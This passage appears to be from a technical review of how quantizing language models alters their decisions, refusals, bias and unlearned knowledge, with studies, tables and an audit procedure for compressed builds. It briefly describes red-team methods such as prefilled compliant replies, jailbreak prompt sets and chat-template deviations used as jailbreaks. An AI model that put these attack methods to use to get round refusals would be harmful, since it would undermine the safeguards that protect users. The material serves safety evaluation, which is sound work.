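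### Testing the noise model on reward models

The most thorough test of the formula used reward models, which score replies for quality. Developers use these scores to train chat models and to pick the best of several replies. In this test, the decision is which of two replies scores higher, and the margin is the difference between their scores.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressed eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights with four 4-bit quantizers, in 30 combinations. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of replies, compression changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of a model's decisions. In the clearest case of changes cancelling out, a model with 1 billion weights changed 119 decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

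As the formula predicts, most flips occurred at small margins, with at least 89% in every combination involving a margin smaller than 2σ. But when Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of the pairs and used it to predict flips on the other half, the formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations. For the model whose accuracy barely changed, the predicted flip rate was 7.3% and the actual rate was 3.8%. The researchers have no explanation for the gap.

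The margin was much better at showing which decisions were at risk. In about 93% of random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped decision, the flipped one had the smaller margin. Counting the flips in a sample of 200 problems and assuming the same rate elsewhere gave a more accurate estimate of how many decisions would flip, with an average error of 1.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the formula.

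Counting flips works less well when the new prompts are harder or easier than the sample. Shewale and colleagues tested this with 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. The flip rate from RewardBench differed from the rate on these problems by 3.4 points on average, while the formula's estimate, with σ measured on RewardBench, was off by 0.6. Another curve based on the margin did at least as well, so the improvement came from using margins, not from assuming a normal distribution. An auditor who has only tested easy requests could use the same approach to estimate the flip rate on harder ones, by running the original model on them and measuring its margins.

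The mathematics problems also show that making a test harder doesn't always make it more sensitive. In the four smaller models of one family, round-to-nearest made 146 decisions worse and 54 better. Shewale and colleagues then had a stronger model write more persuasive wrong solutions, expecting a larger effect, but found no significant effect in any model. Many of the new solutions had also fooled the original, so compression had no correct decision to change in those cases. Likewise, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) that works on the original can't reveal a refusal lost to compression. The most informative prompts are the ones the original only just refuses.

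Larger models had more reserve by this measure. In one family compressed with the same quantizer, the share of decisions with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that larger GPT-2 models tolerate more damage.

A smaller error inside the network did not guarantee fewer flipped decisions. In the layers that Shewale and colleagues checked in the 1-billion-weight model, GPTQ typically produced about a third as much output error as round-to-nearest, but it flipped 9.2% of decisions, compared with 7.0% for round-to-nearest. As with plaques and tangles, an accurate measure of damage can still be the wrong one for predicting symptoms.

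### Models that generate their decisions

A chat model decides whether to refuse by generating text rather than outputting a refusal score. This makes it more like a generative judge, a language model that compares two replies and writes "A" or "B". For generative judges in the same study, the formula predicted too few flips in two of six combinations. In the worse case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Some of these flips had margins of three to five times σ, where a normal distribution would produce almost none.

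The formula also seems to underestimate how often refusals flip. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam, who measured refusal margins at the first token of the reply. Random noise in the weights predicted fewer flips than 4-bit rounding caused. The refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the original model, so the margin still identified the vulnerable decisions. An auditor can therefore use margins to choose prompts, but can't rely on the formula's flip rate as an upper limit.

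Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests the formula on two models that can choose several tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. Among nearly tied choices, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% the formula predicts at a margin of zero. The predicted flip rates differed from the observed rates by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points in the two models. This was an easier test than the one on reward models, because the researchers chose σ to fit the flips.

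*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports on models that choose from a fixed list of answers. In one of them, the original gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in a 4-bit build. But the build also changed its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. That hardly matters for a general benchmark, but if a service receives millions of dangerous requests, a similar rate could mean hundreds of harmful answers to requests that the original confidently refuses.

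These exceptions may arise partly because σ varies between inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on the same passages of web text. The average correlation was 0.82, so the passages with the largest errors under one method usually had the largest errors under another. An average σ would understate the risk for such inputs, and trying a different quantizer might not help much.

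### Shrinking and shifting margins

The noise model assumes that margins are as likely to grow as to shrink. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama dispute this in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). According to Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, they propose that quantization changes margins roughly along a straight line, and that this line predicts flip rates in 16 language models:

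m′ ≈ c · m + b

The slope *c* is usually below one, so margins shrink towards zero. Shrinkage alone never flips a decision, because every margin keeps its sign. With c = 0.6 and b = 0, a margin of 3 becomes 1.8, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a margin of −0.5 becomes −0.3. The build makes the same decisions as the original, so its churn is zero.

It has lost 40% of its reserve, however, and the loss appears as soon as something else disturbs the margins. That could be the random part of the rounding error, or a later change such as rounding the stored intermediate results. With added noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of a flip becomes:

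P(flip) = Φ(−c · |m| / σ)

If σ is 1, shrinking the margins by 40% raises the flip rate proportionally more for firmer refusals. The rate rises from 0.1% to 3.6% at an original margin of 3, and from 31% to 38% at an original margin of 0.5.

*HiFA4* (2026) gives an example of margins shrinking while answers stay correct. The researchers selected questions from two benchmarks that the original model and two 4-bit versions all answered correctly, then measured the gap between the scores of the two likeliest tokens. The gaps were noticeably smaller in the version with the simpler 4-bit format than in the original. Accuracy could not show this difference because all three versions scored 100% on those questions.

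Khan and Tiwari looked for shrinkage but found a shift. They tested a different kind of model, an encoder with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and chooses from a list of options. Their margin compares the original model's chosen option with the best of the others, so it is always positive before compression.

| Weights rounded to | Slope *c* | Offset *b* | Standard deviation of remaining error | Decisions flipped |
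|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 bits | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 bits | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 bits | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 bits | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

At 4 bits, margins dropped by 0.43 on average, whether they were large or small. Even without noise, that shift can flip a decision with a margin of 0.3, which becomes −0.13, but it matters much less for a margin of 3. Some of the shift may come from how Khan and Tiwari define the margin. With several rival options, random errors will often raise the score of at least one, which lowers the margin even if the errors average zero.

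The reward models showed both patterns, depending on the quantizer. On the mathematics problems, round-to-nearest shrank the smallest model's margins by 41%, while another quantizer widened the largest model's margins by 5%. When Shewale and colleagues added a slope and an offset to the noise model, its predictions on new data improved in only 17 of the 30 combinations. Quantization therefore shrinks margins in some builds but not in all of them.

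The pattern a build follows strongly affects its refusals. Shrinkage of the refusal margin defined earlier brings both refusals and compliances closer to the threshold. A negative offset weakens every refusal and strengthens every compliance, so the build refuses less often, while a positive offset makes it refuse more often.

Kaya found signs of an offset in two small chat models. With the actual errors from 4-bit rounding, one model became more likely to continue a harmful reply that had been started for it, and the other became less likely to comply with jailbreaks. If rounding were noise with no preferred direction, reversing the sign of every error would make no difference on average. Reversing the errors also reversed the estimated change in each model's behaviour, although neither reversed effect was statistically significant by itself. Random errors of the same size had an average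 effect close to zero.

### Updates smaller than the rounding step

Compression might also damage safety behaviour by undoing the training that produced it. If the later training that teaches refusal changes the weights by much less than the rounding step, many weights will round to the same values as they would have without that training.

Something similar happens to unlearning, which is extra training to make a finished model forget particular material, such as copyrighted books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models trained with the methods designed to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

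The table below gives results for one of these methods on the novels. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |

Quantization did not raise the score of the retrained control model, so rounding can't supply text that a model never learned. The unlearned model must therefore still have contained the novels in some form. GPTQ and AWQ didn't prevent the problem, as their results on the news articles were almost the same as those of plain rounding.

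Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the small weight changes that unlearning methods make to protect the model's other abilities. The 4-bit step is sixteen times as wide as the 8-bit step, so most weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation.

Zhang and colleagues write that a change has to exceed the rounding step to survive. That is too strict, because a weight close to the boundary between two allowed values can cross it after a tiny change. Let s be the step and δ an update smaller than s. Boundaries are s apart, so if a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two of them, then:

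P(rounded weight changes) = |δ| / s

Rounding erases most of the individual updates, but a weight that crosses a boundary moves by a whole step, s. The average change is therefore (|δ| / s) × s = |δ|, the same size and direction as the original update.

Suppose s is 0.10 and training adds 0.001 to each of 10,000 weights, a total of 10. After rounding, about 100 of the weights are one step higher, and the other 9,900 or so round to the same values as before training. The total change is still about 10, with a standard deviation of about 1. In a group of only 100 weights, the expected change is one step of 0.10, and there is a 37% chance that no weight changes.

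The rounding of most weights back to their old values therefore can't fully explain why forgotten text returns. Each layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so a consistent update should survive on average, with some extra noise. The forgetting may have had so little reserve that this noise was enough to undo it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers some support for this. Its method trains a model so that the forgetting persists when the weights change slightly, and less of the forgotten knowledge returns at 4 bits.

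Larger updates also help, which is consistent with both explanations. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate and changed only the most relevant parts of the network, the 4-bit score for one method on the novels fell from 70.9 to 16.1. But the stronger training had side effects. With another method, it cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) avoided the reversal, with a score for reproducing the novels of about 0.9 both before and after 4-bit quantization.

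If rounding erased safety training in the same way, a 4-bit chat model would behave much like a 4-bit base model and refuse far less often. At least one of Kaya's results contradicts this. On jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and its 4-bit build 34.8%. Rounding clearly changed how the model handled these requests, but erasure would have raised compliance rather than lowered it.

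An auditor who has both the base model and the chat model can test for erasure directly. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) defines a "Bin-Change Fraction", the share of edited weights whose rounded values the edit changes. To apply this measure to safety training, the auditor would compare the rounded weights of the base and chat models. A low fraction would justify a closer look but would not prove that the training had been lost, since the average change can survive in a small share of the weights. The auditor would also need to check whether the build's refusal margins had moved towards those of the base model.

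## What quality scores and standard safety benchmarks miss

The noise model implies that a compressed build can lose its weakest refusals while otherwise looking normal. Quality scores may miss this loss, and so could standard safety benchmarks if they test only the behaviour that compression damages least.

### Why an average can hide changed answers

Dutta and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024 with *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, although *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces a similar measure for older models to 2021. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Every scheme except an 8-bit version of GPTQ flipped many answers, up to 13.6%. Pruning a Llama 2 model also steadily increased flips, while accuracy barely changed.

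The gains nearly match the losses, which is surprising because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, whereas a changed wrong answer has only about a one in three chance of becoming right. They match because the original models were less confident when they were wrong, so their wrong answers changed more often. In one 4-bit build of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on a general knowledge benchmark changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

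Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, the compressed model gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes its answer on 53 of the 400 that the original got wrong. If 24 of those 53 new answers are correct, accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, even though 54 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Perplexity can hide errors in the same way. When Dutta and colleagues compared the models token by token, the effect of quantization looked like symmetric noise added to the log probabilities. This noise averages out, so perplexity does not change, but the model generates worse text.

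### Builds that pass on quality but lose refusals

Kadadekar tested the quality-only shortcut on six models from four families, with up to about 7 billion weights each. The study has 51 rows, each combining one model with one format. Six rows are baselines, 34 are GGUF builds from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, five are 4-bit AWQ builds and six are 4-bit GPTQ builds. For each row, Kadadekar used 735 prompts to measure quality and 468 to measure safety. The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer.

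Kadadekar calls a row "hidden-danger" if quality falls by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine rows met both conditions, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. A tenth row, the last in the table below, missed because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
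| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Two other builds, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety. They are less worrying because an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

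None of the GGUF builds at Q4_K_M and above was classed as hidden-danger, and their refusal rates, as scored by the main judge, changed by at most 2.7 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks, and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format that needs only a cautious review.

The size of the losses depends on how one counts refusals. The table evidently uses a different measure from the main judge's labels, which show smaller changes. On those labels, AWQ builds changed by at most 56.8 points, GPTQ builds by at most 51.4 and Q3_K_S builds by at most 8.2. The Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B would therefore not count as hidden-danger on the judge's labels alone.

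Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety rise and fall together across the builds of each model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This doesn't show that the relationship really differs between model families. If quality and safety were unrelated, and each of six models were equally likely to show either sign, about 35 of the 36 pairings would have mixed signs by chance. The result gives no reason to trust quality as a guide to safety.

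Perplexity did no better in a test of stereotyping. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. They chose 12,148 questions that don't give enough information to answer them, so the right choice is always "unknown". They ran each question five times. Among the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer, they counted those on which the compressed model chose it at least once.

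| Model | Perplexity at 4 bits | New stereotypes at 4 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits | New stereotypes at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.0% | 2.2% | +27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | +2.8% | 5.6% | +10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +10.5% | 3.4% | +83.3% | 21.1% |

Anyone choosing between these models by the smallest rise in perplexity would pick Mistral at either precision, even though it gave new stereotyped answers to more than twice the share of questions that Qwen did. A large enough rise in perplexity is still a warning, as with Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits.

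Some of these new stereotypes would have appeared without compression. The models' answers were partly random, so an original model that avoided a stereotype in five runs might have given it in a sixth. This effect seems small, since only 0.1% to 0.9% of the 8-bit builds' answers counted as newly stereotyped.

### Whether the largest losses came from faulty builds

The quality scores of the two worst builds in Kadadekar's study rose by more than 8 points, which is suspicious because rounding the weights should not make a model much better. The rise suggests that these builds were replying differently from the original, perhaps because something other than rounding had changed.

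Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp but used AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ for the others. The baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ results would reflect both rounding and any effect of switching programs. One possible difference is in how the programs handled the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research in which departing from the template a model learned in training worked as a jailbreak. If one program applied the template and another didn't, refusals could collapse for reasons unrelated to compression.

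Results also varied widely between models that ran in the same software, which is some evidence against a general fault. Mistral 7B lost 12 to 16 points, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 7B were not classed as hidden-danger. When a second judge relabelled the replies, none of the ten rows in the table changed category, so a quirk of one judge doesn't explain the losses. But relabelling can't show whether the builds were working properly.

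The simplest way to find out would be to run the 16-bit originals in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds. A tester could also add random errors of matching size to the original, as Kaya did. Until someone does this, the three GGUF builds in the table are the cleanest evidence, because they apparently ran in the same software as their baselines. They lost 11 to 14 points, and all used formats below Q4_K_M.

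Even if the worst builds were faulty, they would still be evidence against testing only quality before release. A pre-release check should catch faulty builds, but these would have passed a quality check with better scores than the original model. It is still uncertain whether 4-bit rounding alone can remove more than half of a model's refusals.

### Internal probes and the wording of refusals

A full safety test takes time, so Kadadekar looked for quicker ways to spot a dangerous build. Four of these were measurements inside the network, which Kadadekar made on the six original models and the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds.

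- The uncertainty of the model's first token changed about as much in hidden-danger builds as in the others.
- The refusal direction, along which a model's internal activations differ between refusing and complying, barely moved. Its cosine similarity to the original's direction, where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.97 in every build.
- Changes in how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy did not separate dangerous builds from safe ones.
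- Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. The difference was far too large to be chance, but it was just as large in the safe builds.

There were only eleven compressed builds, seven of them hidden-danger, so a moderately useful measurement could easily have looked useless. The refusal direction is still informative. A build can keep almost exactly the same direction and refuse much less often, so an unchanged direction doesn't prove that a build is safe.

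The wording of refusals was a better indicator. A model with intact refusals tends to open them in the same few ways, but in the dangerous builds the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar combined four features into a Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI): the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals were spread across openings, and their average length.

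RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one feature between the original and the build, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, the share of distinct openings rose by 41 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build's index was 0.43, above Kadadekar's high-risk threshold of 0.40.

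Of the 45 compressed builds, 23 scored below 0.10, the limit for low risk. All ten builds in the table were among the other 22, so a team that ran safety tests only on those 22 would have tested all ten. But Kadadekar set the weights and cut-offs using the same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, although the features and cut-offs were still chosen using the full set. The share of distinct openings alone was enough to find nine of the ten, so the other three features added little.

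The index can also miss a model that refuses nothing. Kadadekar tried it on published replies from two different models, one of which refused none of 100 harmful requests. The score was 0, nominally the lowest possible risk, because there were no refusals whose wording could change. Kadadekar reports this case as insufficient data. To calculate the index, a tester must also send harmful requests to both the original and the build, so it mostly saves the work of labelling the replies.

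Kadadekar's results are limited to small models and short English conversations, scored by automated judges. The two judges agreed on 91% of replies to plainly harmful requests, but only 86% of replies to jailbreaks and 74% of answers in a test of truthfulness. Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter than the main judge about replies that wrapped harmful content in disclaimers.

### Safety benchmarks that barely move

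A safety benchmark is useful only if its score falls when a model becomes less safe. One way to check this is to test a model that has been deliberately modified not to refuse requests. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested such a version of Llama 3.1 8B in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They could not distinguish it from the ordinary model by its score on a multiple-choice safety benchmark, and it did better on questions about illegal activities, so a model can evidently pick safe answers without being willing to refuse.

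Their own benchmark of 1,067 difficult open questions did separate the two versions. It also showed differences between quantized builds that the older XSafety benchmark missed.

Scores on a test of actual refusals can also stay the same when a model is compressed. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-weight model, at four levels of precision. Most of the tests had clear right answers, but one required the model to write freely on subjects where it might produce a stereotype unprompted. The figures below are percentages, and the bits per weight come from the files themselves.

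| Bits per weight | 16.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses plainly harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Refuses harmless requests that sound alarming | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Chooses "unknown" on BBQ | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| General knowledge | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Volunteers a stereotype (independent judge) | not tested | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Volunteers a stereotype (judge from the Qwen family) | not tested | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

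In this model, refusals of plain requests outlasted general knowledge, which is the opposite of a hidden loss of safety. But the same builds produced a stereotype in about one in four open-ended answers, which a tester who looked only at the top three rows would miss.

Ferrara argues that compression makes open-ended answers more biased, but the evidence is mixed. The independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated a similar share of answers as biased at all three precisions it covered, and there is no figure for the 16-bit original, which might have been just as biased. The share that the Qwen judge rated as biased did rise steadily with compression, but in a smaller comparison its ratings did not correlate with those of two independent judges, so Ferrara calls the increase provisional.

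A second test gives better support. Ferrara asked the builds to continue biased passages, using about 960 prompts at each precision. As precision fell from 5.2 to 2.8 bits, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% as scored by the independent judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% as scored by the Qwen judge.

Ferrara uses the noise model to explain the contrast between refusals and open-ended answers. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which should give those refusals wide margins. They rarely train models to avoid stereotypes in free writing, so that behaviour should have narrower margins and fail sooner. Quantizers may make this worse, because their calibration text rarely exercises the weights that matter for bias. This explanation fits the results, but Ferrara didn't measure the margins.

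If the explanation is right, a refusal score based on plainly worded requests has the same weakness as a memory test with a ceiling. The standard lists of requests can also leave out whole areas of use, such as other languages. According to Ferrara, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found the worst damage in those languages.

### Bias scores that conceal opposite changes

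Even a benchmark that covers the right behaviour can mislead if testers look only at its average score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen compressed ten chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights in five ways each and tested the 50 resulting models on 13 bias datasets, comparing 5.1 million replies in all. In tests where the average bias score showed no significant change, up to 21% of replies still flipped between biased and unbiased.

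After a correction for the large number of comparisons, 11.4% of the averages changed significantly, about equally often for better and for worse. About 2% changed with 8-bit rounding, compared with 9% to 13% with the various 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable, whereas Dutta and colleagues had found fewer flips in larger ones.

The 21% figure comes from a dataset of multi-turn conversations, in which another language model, Llama Guard 3, classified each reply as biased or unbiased. Hua and colleagues checked this classifier on other datasets of free-form writing. On two of them, only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real, so the 21% may be too high.

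Two multiple-choice datasets, which need no judge, had flip rates of 13% to 14%. One was BBQ, but the flips there are weak evidence that firm decisions changed. Hua and colleagues selected the option whose wording the model found most probable, which gave the "unknown" option almost no chance. The models' typical uncertainty was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value produced by an even split between two of three options. Most choices were therefore nearly even, and a small disturbance could easily change them. Ferrara's model, by contrast, chose "unknown" about 97% of the time, so the same benchmark can look stable or unstable depending on the model and the scoring method.

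Fewer than 1% of replies changed on a dataset where the models declined to judge with near certainty. Both results fit the idea that how well a decision survives compression depends on its margin.

Averages can also hide changes that affect particular groups. On BBQ, the share of biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5 14B, while the share about men rose by 18.6 points in a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5 0.5B. These are the most extreme results among many combinations of group and build, so chance probably exaggerates them. Averaged over all the models, the share fell by 1.1 points for short people and rose by 1.6 points for men. A company releasing a particular build should look at that build's results, since the errors of other builds won't cancel out its own.

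### How often 4-bit builds stay as safe as the original

Several studies found that most 4-bit builds were about as safe as their originals. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports tests of nine chat models from six families, with about 322,000 replies in total. For seven of the nine, the attack success rate of a 4-bit AWQ build was no higher than the original's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model at full precision, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

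This is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's study, in which four of the five AWQ builds failed. The two studies tested different models, and Kadadekar's were mostly small. They also used different measures, one counting refusals and the other harmful replies. But if AWQ routinely removed a large share of refusals, Prasad and Pal should have seen more than one or two clear failures. Their results add to the suspicion that something besides rounding contributed to the largest losses in Kadadekar's study.

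Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized variants of four models and found that compression could weaken safety, but that no method was consistently the safest. At 4 bits the losses were generally small. The 4-bit builds scored slightly better on average than the originals on the multiple-choice benchmark, but that benchmark could not detect the removal of a model's refusals either.

The safest method for one model could be the worst for another. A quantizer called QUIK gave the safest 4-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B but performed poorly on Mistral 7B, where AWQ did best. The 2-bit builds lost more safety, especially for Llama. Even methods that continue training while the weights are quantized produced less safe models.

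These studies are good evidence that 4-bit compression doesn't usually destroy a model's safety. They are weaker evidence that individual refusals survive, because the attack success rate can stay the same even if the compressed model answers some harmful prompts the original refused and refuses others the original answered.

Prasad and Pal varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it often changed the average attack success rate only modestly but made the models' decisions much less stable. Their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% in the most vulnerable case. When individual replies are compared at high temperatures, some of the disagreement between a build and its original may therefore come from random word choice rather than compression.

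## Comparing a compressed model with its original

Random word choice is not the only thing besides compression that can make a build's replies differ from the original's. A different server program or even a different date in the prompt can do it too. To isolate the effect of compression, a tester holds everything except the weights fixed, then measures how much the replies vary anyway. The procedure has seven steps:

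1. Send the same prompts to the original and the build, with the same chat template and in the same software.
2. Fix the decoding, usually by always picking the likeliest token (greedy decoding).
3. Label the replies blind, so that whoever or whatever labels them doesn't know which model wrote which.
4. Measure the noise floor, meaning the churn that comes from changes that should not matter.
5. Use a paired test, which compares the two models prompt by prompt.
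6. Check the net shift against a tolerance chosen before seeing any results.
7. Send harmless prompts as well, to find out whether the build has started to refuse those.

Kaya followed this procedure with three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main builds used round-to-nearest at 4 bits, and an 8-bit build of each model served as the noise floor. Llama's chat template inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to keep the prompts identical across days.

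The tests had two settings. In the "forced start", the models received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. Refusals are weakest after such a prefill, so any loss of safety behaviour should be easiest to see there. The prefills came from a copy of each original model edited to stop refusing, and every build of a model continued from the same tokens. In the "free start", the models received 400 jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection and wrote their replies from the beginning.

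A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply complied with the request, fully or in part. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them.

### Labels that change without a net shift

Kaya used greedy decoding to regenerate 100 replies from each of the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B models, and every token was the same. Any difference between an original and its compressed version run in the same software therefore came from the weights.

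The 8-bit builds predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but they rarely produced the same replies. The table below gives results for the forced start, where a positive shift means more compliance.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Churn at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Net shift at 8 bits (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
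| Churn at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Net shift at 4 bits (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Many replies to a forced start are close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny error can change one early token, and the rest of the reply then follows from the new token. At 8 bits, between 3% and 10% of the labels changed, but the compliance rates barely moved because the changes went in both directions.

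One changed label is therefore not evidence that compression had an effect. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B changed 18.5% of the labels with no net shift. When Kaya turned on random sampling, the labels differed between two runs of the original Llama on 18.9% of prompts, and between a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%. For this model and these prompts, the 4-bit build differed from the original about as much as two runs of the original differed from each other.

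Most deployed chat models use random sampling, so a tester may want to collect several replies per prompt instead of one greedy reply. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging several replies therefore makes smaller differences detectable.

An 8-bit build is an imperfect null because it is also compressed, and that compression could have a real effect. A llama.cpp 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than its original, although the difference was no longer significant once Kaya corrected for the number of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

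### Noise from software and hardware

A model's answers can also change when its weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the program and how many requests the server processes together.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions. They repeated the run, switched programs, used one graphics processor instead of eight, and moved to an older type of processor. Each of these flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores from right to wrong or back, and none caused a significant loss of accuracy.

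Blagojevich and Sunderland compared such effects directly with those of compression in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They tested two models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that pick one answer from a fixed list. The table shows how many answers changed out of the same 2,400. An engine is the program that runs the model, a batch is a set of requests processed together, and a kernel is the low-level routine that does the arithmetic.

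| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting the vLLM engine, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restarting vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Switching engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Switching kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Compressing to Q8_0 in llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| Compressing to FP8 in vLLM | 51 | 39 |
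| Compressing to Q4_K_M in llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| Compressing to NVFP4 in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Every 4-bit build changed far more answers than any restart or change of software. The Q8_0 builds changed far fewer, and a tester would have trouble telling them apart from the restart that changed the most answers.

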